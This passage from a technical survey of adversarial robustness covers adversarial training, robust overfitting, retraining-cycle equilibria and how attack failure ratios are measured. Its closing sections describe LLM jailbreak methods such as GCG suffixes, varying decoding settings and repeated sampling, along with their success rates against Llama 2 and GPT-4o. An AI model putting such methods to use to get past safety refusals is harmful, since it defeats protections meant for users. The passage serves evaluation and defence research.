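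The strength of the attack used in training matters more. When Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large ε, the network learned to handle that narrow set of examples and showed no robustness to PGD. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that starting each FGSM step from a random point within the limit, instead of from the original image, raised robust accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 44.0%. A slightly longer step raised it to 46.1%, but an even longer step brought it back to 0%, a failure they call catastrophic overfitting.

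A network also needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks, doubling the size each time. The small ones could learn the digits from clean images, but when trained on PGD examples they predicted the same digit every time. The training images can be pictured as points that a straight line separates. If each point becomes a box of permitted changes, the line may cut through some of the boxes, and only a more complicated boundary will pass between them. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), large, carefully designed networks typically reach substantially higher robust accuracy than compact ones under the same training.

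Most of the computing time goes to the attack. With *N* attack steps before each weight update, training takes roughly *N* times as long as usual. Wong and colleagues put the training time of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 4,966 minutes, more than three days, and their own FGSM training at 12 minutes. That comparison exaggerates the saving from FGSM, because they also used a different network and general tricks for fast training, such as lower-precision arithmetic. With the same tricks, PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% robust accuracy, compared with 46.1% for FGSM.

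### The cost in clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training, about eight points more than with adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier seen adversarial training raise clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found both effects, depending on the size of the training set. With few training images, adversarial examples act as useful extra data, especially on MNIST. As the training set grows, this benefit shrinks, and adversarial training eventually lowers clean accuracy.

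Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss may be unavoidable, and prove it for an artificial task. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features each vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, around an average that leans slightly towards the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each leaning toward the correct sign by 0.03. One alone is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can make the average lean 0.03 the wrong way, so a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong under attack. A change that small cannot turn a strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

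No combination of the features avoids this conflict. The strong feature is +1 while the weak ones point to −1 in 5% of the −1 cases without an attacker, and in 95% of the +1 cases with one. The classifier cannot tell these two groups apart, so every percentage point it gains on clean data by relying on the weak features can lower its accuracy under attack by 19 points. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% at most 19%. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

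*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that these attacked inputs are not proper adversarial examples. In ordinary data, an input whose weak features all lean towards −1 almost certainly belongs to class −1, so the attack has arguably changed the correct label. This objection is reasonable for the artificial task. For real images, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that close pairs of images from different classes are too rare to appear in the benchmark test sets. If so, a classifier could be both accurate and robust on those sets, and the loss would come from current training methods. The loss would then be avoidable in principle, but developers would still need a way to avoid it.

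Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, treat the balance as something the developer should set. They split the *robust error*, the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of examples the classifier gets wrong with no attack. The boundary error is the share of examples it gets right that are close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under its hardest attack, the robust error of 54.2% is the sum of 12.7% natural error and 41.5% boundary error.

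Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

loss on the clean input + (1/λ) · max over δ of the difference between the outputs for *x* and *x* + δ.

The second term penalises the network for changing its answer, without using the correct label. If 1/λ is very large, the network can do best by giving every input the same answer, which makes it perfectly stable but useless. If 1/λ is very small, training is close to ordinary training. *SORA* (2026) sets 1/λ to 6, the value Zhang and colleagues recommend for CIFAR-10, and searches for the maximum with ten PGD steps. Zhang and colleagues reported robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most about 47% for the defences in an earlier review.

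The trade-off is still present in 2026. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls it hard to handle and lists attempts to reduce it, from adding unlabelled data to giving some training inputs more weight. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared published robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same or similar design and found that the robust ones were substantially less accurate on clean images. At ε = 8/255, the robust models had 82% to 94% accuracy on clean images and 27% to 64% under AutoAttack. The exception was a set of CIFAR-10 models for which the permitted changes were limited by total distance instead of per pixel. Some robust models in that set matched the ordinary model's clean accuracy.

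Progress with networks of moderate size has been slow. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a recent method on a wide network reached 86.4% clean accuracy and 52.7% under 20-step PGD, compared with Mądry and colleagues' 87.3% and 45.8% in 2017. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the newer network's accuracy was 48.1%. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks methods by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. This gives the two equal weight, though a spam filter's owner and a photo app's developer would probably weigh them differently.

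### Robust overfitting

Ordinary neural networks usually keep improving on new data, or at least do not get worse, with long training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. They call this *robust overfitting*.

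On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the robust error on test images fell to its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the size of the weight updates, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. It rose from a low of 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on the much larger ImageNet with ε = 4/255. A developer who measured failures only on attacked training images would miss this rise, because the error on those images fell steadily throughout training.

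The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%. The best version they could have picked by looking at the test set itself had 46.7%, so a small held-out set was enough. (These errors are higher than 43.2% because the network was smaller.)

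Early stopping also changes how newer methods compare with plain PGD training. The best published robust error for TRADES was 43.4%, but it rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end, so the published result depended on stopping early. When they also stopped plain PGD training early, using the same network design and the same attack, it reached 42.3%. Much of the apparent improvement from the newer training objective therefore came from the choice of when to stop. Both early-stopped results used the test set to pick the best version, so they slightly understate the error.

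Other standard remedies for overfitting did not beat early stopping. Penalising large weights left the final robust error at 53% to 55%. Masking out random patches of the training images brought it to 48.8%, and blending pairs of images brought it to 49.1%. Larger networks had lower robust error, but still got worse late in training. Only extra data combined with early stopping gave a clear gain. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images whose labels came from an ordinary classifier, and the best robust error fell to 40.2%. However, the error varied widely between passes through the data and averaged 47.1% at the end of training, no better than early stopping alone.

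The benefit of extra data fits with theory. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites earlier results showing that robust learning can need significantly more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple settings. *PRBench* (2025) reports that adversarial training still suffers significantly from robust overfitting, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* calls this a central failure mode that early stopping and averaging the weights over time only partly relieve. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have developed separate fixes for robust overfitting and for the sudden collapse seen in FGSM training, and proposes a common framework for both.

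## Whether the cycle settles on a robust classifier

RAD stops when a full round of attacks finds no new examples, but this does not show that the classifier is robust. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for this point in the cycle. The guarantee assumes a perfect attack, and it can hold even for a classifier that fails under attack every time.

### What RAD guarantees when it stops

Li and colleagues define a classifier's adversarial risk as its total loss on the training data after the attacker has replaced every malicious message with its best altered version, plus the usual penalty on large weights. This is a loss on training messages, not a failure rate on new ones. They prove that when RAD stops,

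lowest adversarial risk that any weights could achieve ≤ loss on the enlarged training data.

The proof has four steps:

1. Take the final weights, which minimise the loss on the enlarged data. This loss is a sum over the legitimate messages, the original malicious messages and all their stored versions, plus the weight penalty.
2. RAD has stopped, so for every malicious message the attack on the final classifier returns a version that is already in the data. The loss on that version is therefore one of the terms in the sum.
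3. For each malicious message, delete every other term. No loss is negative, so the sum cannot rise. What remains is the final classifier's own adversarial risk.
4. That risk is at least as high as the lowest one achievable.

Suppose a message has a loss of 0.1 originally and losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on its stored versions, and the attack returns the last of these. The message contributes 1.0 to the loss on the enlarged data and 0.4 to the adversarial risk. Step 3 is stronger than the proposition because it limits the risk of the classifier the developer has. The attack can do little damage on the training messages if the loss on the enlarged data is small, but the bound is almost uninformative if that loss is large. Each stored version adds to the loss.

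Step 2 fails if the developer deletes stored examples or gives them less weight, since the term it needs may then be missing or too small. It also fails if a real attacker searches better than the attack used in training. If a spammer finds a version of the message above with a loss of 2.0, that version is not in the data, so the total of 1.0 no longer limits the damage. For a weighted-sum filter with continuous features, Li and colleagues' attack can compute the best reply. For many other combinations of filter and attacker, finding the best reply is NP-hard, which means no known efficient method always works.

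Li and colleagues therefore prove a second bound, for a search that sometimes misses the attacker's best reply. This bound is the number of the attacker's successes plus an allowance for misses. With 1,000 malicious messages and a 1% chance of a miss on each, the allowance is about 19 errors for a bound that holds with 95% probability. In their experiments, the chance of a miss fell quickly towards zero as they restarted the search from more random points. The allowance covers only attackers with the same aims and costs as the modelled one, so a spammer who alters messages in a way the model leaves out can still succeed.

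Both bounds also require RAD to stop. It must eventually stop if there are finitely many possible altered messages, but with continuous features, the attack could keep returning slightly different versions forever.

### Training only on the latest examples

A developer who discards old examples loses even this guarantee. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) models such a cycle as a game in which an attacker and a defender take turns. The attacker makes the most harmful permitted change to every input, and the defender then trains the best possible classifier on the changed inputs alone. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's loss is the other's gain. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's features, with no intercept, and outputs +1 or −1 to match the sum's sign.

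Each feature has an average of μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1. Balcan and colleagues call a feature *non-robust* if the size of μ is at most ε, which means the attacker can move each class's average to zero or past it. FGSM makes the worst change against a weighted sum of the features. It shifts each feature by ε against the sign of its weight for all of class +1, and by ε in the opposite direction for all of class −1.

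Suppose μ and the current weight are both positive. The attack lowers the average of class +1 to μ − ε, which is usually below zero, and raises the average of class −1 by ε. The feature then points to the wrong class, so the defender's best weight on the changed data is negative. A negative weight makes the attacker shift the averages the other way. The average of class +1 becomes μ + ε, so the feature points to the right class again and the defender's best weight is positive.

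In this example, a single feature always equals 0.3 in class +1 and −0.3 in class −1, and ε = 0.5. The table follows class +1, and the values for class −1 are the same with the signs reversed.

| Round | Training input | Weight | Failures on training inputs | Fresh attack moves input to | Failures on fresh examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | positive | 0% | −0.2 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.2 | negative | 0% | 0.8 | 100% |
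| 2 | 0.8 | positive | 0% | −0.2 | 100% |
| 3 | −0.2 | negative | 0% | 0.8 | 100% |

Each new classifier correctly classifies all of the previous round's adversarial examples and none of the new ones, and this pattern repeats forever. In rounds 1 and 3, the classifier also misclassifies every unaltered input.

No classifier can use this feature to be right on both classes under attack. The attacker can place a class +1 input anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8 and a class −1 input anywhere from −0.8 to 0.2, so an input between −0.2 and 0.2 could come from either class.

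Balcan and colleagues show that the weights can fail to converge even when a robust feature is available. Their data resemble the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature that usually equals the label and many weak ones. Every new classifier puts a substantial share of its weight on the weak features if ε is more than twice the average of each weak feature and both the number of weak features and the penalty on large weights are big enough. Those weights cannot keep the same sign from one round to the next, so the classifier never converges.

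A test of whether the cycle settles on a robust classifier used one strong feature that was right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with an average of 0.01. Attacks were limited to ε = 0.02. The classifier produced by the cycle got every clean input right and every attacked input wrong. A classifier that used only the strong feature would have been right about 70% of the time on both clean and attacked inputs.

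### Keeping every example

If the developer in the one-feature example keeps all the examples for both classes, the data after the first attack contain 0.3 and −0.2 for class +1, and −0.3 and 0.2 for class −1. No weight classifies all four inputs correctly. With the logistic loss, the best weight is about 1.6. It is positive because 0.3 is further from zero than −0.2, so classifying the original inputs correctly reduces the loss more than classifying the altered ones correctly.

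The attack on the retrained classifier moves class +1 to −0.2 again. That example is already in the data, so the cycle stops after a single retraining, even though a fresh attack still succeeds every time.

If the attack is applied to both classes, all the premises of Li and colleagues' proposition hold here, and so does its conclusion. The total loss on the four training inputs is about 2.70. The lowest achievable adversarial risk is 1.39, reached at a weight of zero, which gives both classes a probability of one half. The bound is correct but far too loose to guarantee any robustness.

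The failure is visible in the training loss. The classifier gets half of the enlarged data wrong, and its average loss is 0.674, barely below the 0.693 it would get by giving both classes equal probability. So a developer should check the final classifier's performance on its stored examples before taking the end of the cycle as evidence of robustness.

### The equilibrium that the cycle misses

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Balcan and colleagues prove that their game has one, and construct it. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full ε but each non-robust feature only by its own average, which centres both classes on zero for that non-robust feature. In the example, this moves 0.3 and −0.3 to 0. The non-robust feature then carries no information about the class, so the defender gives it a weight of zero. Once the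 weight is zero, no other shift of that feature helps the attacker.

They also prove that the classifier is the same in every equilibrium and gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. This classifier is robust only in the sense that it ignores features the attacker can reverse. Its accuracy depends on the remaining features. In the one-feature example, no features are left, so the classifier has no basis for any answer.

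The alternating cycle misses the equilibrium because the attacker overshoots. Shifting a non-robust feature by the full ε makes it informative again, in the wrong direction, and the next classifier uses it. A defender who knows the formula for the worst change can avoid this by putting the formula into the loss before training:

max(0, 1 − *y* · score + ε · sum of the absolute weights).

Here *y* is the correct label, and the last term is the damage the attacker will do given the defender's weights. In the example, the attacker can lower the score for class +1 to 0.3*w* − 0.5|*w*|, where *w* is the weight. This equals −0.2*w* for a positive weight and −0.8|*w*| for a negative one, so the defender does best with *w* = 0.

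Balcan and colleagues prove that this kind of training gives non-robust features no weight in their game. On the artificial data, it reached 70% accuracy both with and without an attack. They also trained classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s at ε = 64/255. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% for training with the formula and about 20% for the alternating cycle. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) similarly recommends, based on a more general theory, optimising the network and the changes to its inputs simultaneously, which adversarial training does not do.

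An equilibrium guarantee also exists for language models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker writes prompts, a defender answers them, and a reward model scores each exchange from −1 to 1. The defender can always refuse for a reward of zero, so at equilibrium it has no reason to give an answer with a negative score. The paper proves that the defender responds safely to every prompt at equilibrium, but acknowledges that reaching this point exactly is hard in practice.

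### Attacking a stand-in for the error

In Balcan and colleagues' game, the attacker always finds the most harmful change. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that with more than two classes the standard attack may maximize the wrong quantity. The attacker wants to raise the classification error, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Because the error jumps between these values, its gradient is useless, so both players use a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class.

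Training uses a loss that stands in for classification error. When suitably scaled, this loss is never smaller than the error, so the defender can limit the error by lowering the loss. But the attacker can't guarantee an error by raising the loss, because the loss can be high even when the classifier's answer is right.

Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can produce either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class gets a probability of 0.11, one wrong class gets 0.09 and the other eight get 0.10 each. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a wrong class gets 0.51. The loss is 2.21 for the first output and 0.71 for the second. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first, where the classifier is still right, and misses the adversarial example. With two classes this cannot happen, because a lower probability for the correct class always means a higher one for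 the other.

Robey and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy. The attacker maximises the margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, which is positive exactly when that wrong class beats the correct one. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the change gives an adversarial example. If it isn't, an adversarial example could still exist, because searches on a neural network are only approximate and may miss the true maximum. BETA also takes more computation, since ten classes require nine searches per image.

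They trained medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and attacked them with several methods, including APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In the table, "best" is the version of the network that early stopping picked, and "last" is the version at the end of training.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best | Under APGD, best | Under APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
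| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA's main advantage is that the network hardly gets worse late in training. With early stopping and the same number of steps, a network trained with BETA is no more robust than one trained with PGD, though its clean accuracy is slightly higher. The standard objective is flawed, but correcting the flaw gained little robustness here.

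When used to test other people's defences, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, with far fewer steps. An existing attack that also tries wrong classes one at a time matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine.

A low loss limits the error under attack, but the weights with the lowest loss need not have the lowest error, which weakens the defender's half of the argument. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that far fewer losses can safely replace the error in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an example with linear classifiers. The best classifier under the hinge loss, which keeps growing as an answer gets more wrong, left 10.4% of inputs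 vulnerable, while the best one under the ramp loss, which levels off, left 1.2%. They also claim that no convex loss, including the hinge loss and the cross-entropy, can safely replace the error under attack for linear classifiers in general, though Robey and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this.

### How far this carries over to deep networks

Balcan and colleagues' proofs assume a formula for the worst change, which neural networks don't have, and a defender who trains to the optimum in every round. How far the defender trains in each round mattered a great deal in their test on a digit classifier. When they updated the classifier with one gradient step per round, the alternating cycle made it about as robust as training with the formula did. Its robust accuracy was about 10 points lower with two steps per round than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three.

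The one-feature example suggests why. A single small step on the altered inputs lowers a positive weight slightly instead of reversing it. The attacker keeps pushing in the same direction until the weight passes zero, then reverses direction, so the weight hovers near zero, which is the equilibrium. The method of Mądry and colleagues, which generates new examples for every batch and makes one small update after each, is much closer to this than to full retraining. The endless flipping is therefore mainly a concern for developers who retrain fully on only the newest examples.

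Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) prove in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network reaches a low loss on attacked training data, under assumptions they consider natural. This doesn't guarantee robustness on new data, as robust overfitting shows.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* that robust overfitting depends on the size of the weight updates. As long as they kept this size constant, robustness stayed steady during PGD training on CIFAR-10. They saved adversarial examples that had fooled the network after 60 passes through the data and retested them after 150 or more. The network still classified fewer than 25% correctly. When they reduced the size of the updates instead, the network learned to classify most of these examples correctly, but its robust accuracy on test images fell.

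Their explanation is that smaller updates let the network memorise misleading details. Suppose an attack adds faint cat-like patterns to a training image of a dog. A network that memorises this image learns to treat those patterns as signs of a dog. An attacker can then make the network classify a new cat image as a dog by strengthening the image's cat-like patterns. The errors fit this account. If the network often mistook one class for another in training before the cut, it made the reverse mistake more often in testing afterwards. Without the cut, this link was almost absent.

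Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the attacker's use of cross-entropy loss. That cannot be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues trained networks against the same loss, and these did not overfit while the learning rate stayed constant. Wang and colleagues also found that a stronger attack after the learning rate is cut reduces overfitting. BETA searches every wrong class, so it may help by being a stronger attack.

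*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a long cycle outside classification, with nine rounds on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Each round retrained KataGo on a mixture of games against the latest attacker and games against itself, then trained the attacker further to beat the new version. KataGo's training set kept the data from all earlier rounds. Unlike the linear classifier that trains only on the latest examples, KataGo did not forget how to handle earlier attacks. With a modest amount of search per move, each version usually beat all earlier attackers.

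KataGo did not become robust either. A newly trained attacker beat the final version in 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above what it needs for superhuman play. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence. The ninth attacker of the cycle still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Both attackers used variants of the original trick, which exploits KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups of stones.

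The attackers did fairly poorly against KataGo in rounds 5, 6 and 8, and a developer might have stopped there. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, could also beat the versions from those rounds. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training and that those versions were no more robust than the last one.

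## The failure ratio: how it is defined and computed

A classifier's failure ratio, like KataGo's results, depends on both the attack and the defence. It also depends on counting choices that papers often don't state, so two testers can report quite different numbers for the same classifier and attack.

### The ratio and the adversarial risk

Suppose a tester runs an attack on *n* inputs, and the attack returns one altered version of each. Then

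failure ratio = (number of altered versions that the classifier gets wrong) / *n*.

A developer would rather know the *adversarial risk*, which is

adversarial risk = probability, for a random input *x*, that the classifier gets *x* + δ wrong for at least one permitted change δ.

The ratio counts an input only if the attack finds a harmful permitted change, while the risk counts it if any such change exists. The attack can miss a harmful change, so the ratio may be lower than the share of attacked inputs that are vulnerable, but it cannot be higher.

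Suppose 600 of 1,000 inputs have a harmful permitted change and the attack finds one for 350 of them. The failure ratio is 35%, so the tester reports a robust accuracy of 65%, but the true robust accuracy is 40%. A better attack would bring the reported figure closer to 40%, but no attack could take it lower. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that computing the true value is intractable in general, so testers have to use the upper limit instead.

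Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the estimate from an attack is biased downwards, so extra test inputs do not reduce this error. A larger test set does help in an ordinary accuracy test, where a random choice of inputs may make a classifier look slightly too good or too bad. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the risk and the estimate the classifier's *obscurity* to that attack, and for one defence they found a gap of 75 percentage points.

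Running the same attack for longer may not help either. PGD with a fixed step and no randomness repeats itself forever once it returns to a point it has already visited. Doldo and colleagues stop the search when this happens, which cuts computation by up to 96% and gives the same result as the full run. A run that starts repeating will never succeed, but the input may still have an adversarial example off the run's path.

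The ratio can exceed the risk because of sampling error or mistakes in judging whether an attack succeeded. A ratio of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way when measured on 100 inputs, and about 1 point when measured on 10,000. Mistakes in judging success occurred with the TextFooler reviews whose correct label had changed.

The limit also applies only to the stated permitted changes. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives an extreme example in which a classifier's risk is 0 for changes within ε and 1 over the wider set of changes that should count.

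### Which inputs, attacks and classes to count

Suppose a classifier gets 9,200 of 10,000 clean test images right, but only 5,000 when the same images are attacked. Its failure ratio over all images is 50%. But it already got 800 of the failed images wrong before the attack. Many testers count only the images that the classifier originally got right, which gives 4,200 failures out of 9,200, or 45.7%.

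This choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose retraining reduces the number of correct answers to 8,000 on clean images and 4,800 under attack. Among images first classified correctly, the failure ratio falls from 45.7% to 40%, even though the classifier now gets fewer images right both with and without an attack. Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, so this could easily happen. Robust accuracy avoids the problem because its denominator is always the whole test set.

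Testers also have to decide how to combine the results of several attacks. If two attacks each break 30% of the images, an attacker who can use both breaks between 30% and 60%, depending on how many images the attacks have in common. The separate ratios don't measure this overlap. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends *attack bundling*, which counts a failure on an image if any of the attacks succeeds on it, then averages over the images.

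Many papers instead report the ratio for the most successful single attack, which can be far lower than the ratio for the bundle. If 100 attacks each break a different one of 100 images, every attack has a ratio of 1%, while the bundle has a ratio of 100%. The gap is usually much smaller in practice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends counting per image, but notes that the best single attack often comes very close to the combined result. In Goodfellow's own test on handwritten digits, a bundle of two versions of PGD and random noise was only slightly stronger than the better version of PGD alone.

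Bundling assumes the attacker can try several attacks on one input and see which works. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can do this in private, but one who has to send every attempt to a live service may lose their account before finding one that works.

Averaging over classes can hide a weak class. If nine classes fail 20% of the time under attack and the tenth always fails, the mean failure rate is 28%. An attacker who can choose the starting image will pick one from the tenth class.

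Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured how much error varies between classes on ImageNet. Under 40 steps of PGD, an ordinary network had a mean error of 94.06%, with a standard deviation of 4.71 points between classes. Adversarial training reduced the mean to 70.32% but raised the standard deviation to 15.77 points. In a class one standard deviation worse than average, the network would still misclassify about 86% of the attacked images.

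They then gave the altered training images an additional label to mark the alteration, and the mean error fell by 37.6 percentage points to 32.70%, with almost the same spread between classes. Their headline figure of 53.50% is the relative reduction. The new error is only six points above the network's error on clean images, but it was measured against a single attack, and a stronger one might well cause more failures.

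### One try or many

An image classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request 99 times and then comply. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 1%, the chance is 9.6% over 10 tries, 39.5% over 50 and 98% over 392.

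The figure of 392 comes from a comparison by Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Huang and colleagues tested two *jailbreaks*, methods of getting a language model to comply with harmful requests, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The first, GCG, adds a string of characters to the request and improves the string over 500 steps. For each request, Huang and colleagues used the final string to generate one response, and they obtained a success ratio of 0.31.

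Their own method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They generated 8 responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if a separate judge program found that response harmful. The ratio was 0.89, and they concluded that their method was more effective.

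The 0.31 estimates how often a single response is harmful, while the 0.89 estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses is. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two figures to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A fairer test would use 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced along the way and count a success if any of them worked.

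They also repeated part of the experiment, generating 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The one-try ratio stayed near 0.2 except at the highest *temperatures*, which make word choice most random. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature.

This is because the one-try ratio is an average over requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the ratio is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the ratio is also 20% after one try, but nearly every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries. Raising the temperature moved the model towards the second case. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but fewer had no chance of succeeding.

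Repeating a request unchanged is therefore a strong baseline for any jailbreak that gets many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a survey by Chu and colleagues (2024) and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. The model gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the survey had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60% on Llama 2. The two teams used different judges, so this comparison is rough.

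A tester can measure how much success rates vary between attacks by repeating each attack. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many almost never worked, but some succeeded fairly often. Averaging the 384 success rates estimates the same quantity as trying each attack once. The individual rates also show whether an attacker could find one attack that works reliably, which a single try of each attack cannot establish.

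### When two ratios are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a failure ratio as an estimate, and argue that a tester must first define the quantity it estimates. Their definition has three parts:

1. A success criterion that settles which responses to a request count as harmful.
2. A distribution of requests, which describes what attackers are expected to ask for.
3. The conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources.

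The criterion, the distribution of requests, and a rule for combining tries determine a probability of success. In practice, the tester uses a judge in place of the criterion and a list of requests in place of the distribution. The failure ratio is the resulting estimate of that probability.

Two ratios can support a claim that one model is safer, or one attack stronger, if they meet two conditions. The first is *conceptual coherence*, meaning that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 fails this condition, even if both numbers are accurate. The second is *measurement validity*, meaning that each ratio accurately measures its underlying probability.

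Coherence is easy to lose because the name "attack success rate" covers several calculations. Suppose a tester combines four harmful requests with three prompt templates, with these results:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | success | success | failure | failure |
| Template B | failure | failure | success | failure |
| Template C | failure | failure | failure | success |

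Four of the 12 attempts succeed, or 33%. The best single template, A, succeeds on two of the four requests, or 50%. For each of the four requests, at least one template succeeds, which gives 100%. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the measure that gives 100% here, while the paper that introduced the jailbreak tool GPTFuzzer uses it for the one that gives 50%. The 50% may also be too high for new requests, because the tester chose template A after seeing how it did on these four.

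The list of requests can make a failure ratio invalid. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate AI companies' usage policies, yet the models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that complying with one would clearly violate the policy, that complying with two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. Several of the requests can be read as questions about only whether the model can do something. A high ratio on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

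### Errors by the judge

The judge may also make mistakes. Let α be the true share of responses that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. With one try per request, the ratio will on average be

expected ratio = *t* · α + *f* · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both fail half the time, so α = 0.5, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured failure ratio is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the ratio is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The second model looks much less safe, even though the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

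A tester who knows *t* and *f* for each model can correct for this by computing α = (ratio − *f*) / (*t* − *f*), which gives 0.5 for both models. To estimate *t* and *f*, the tester needs people to check a sample of responses from each model separately. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

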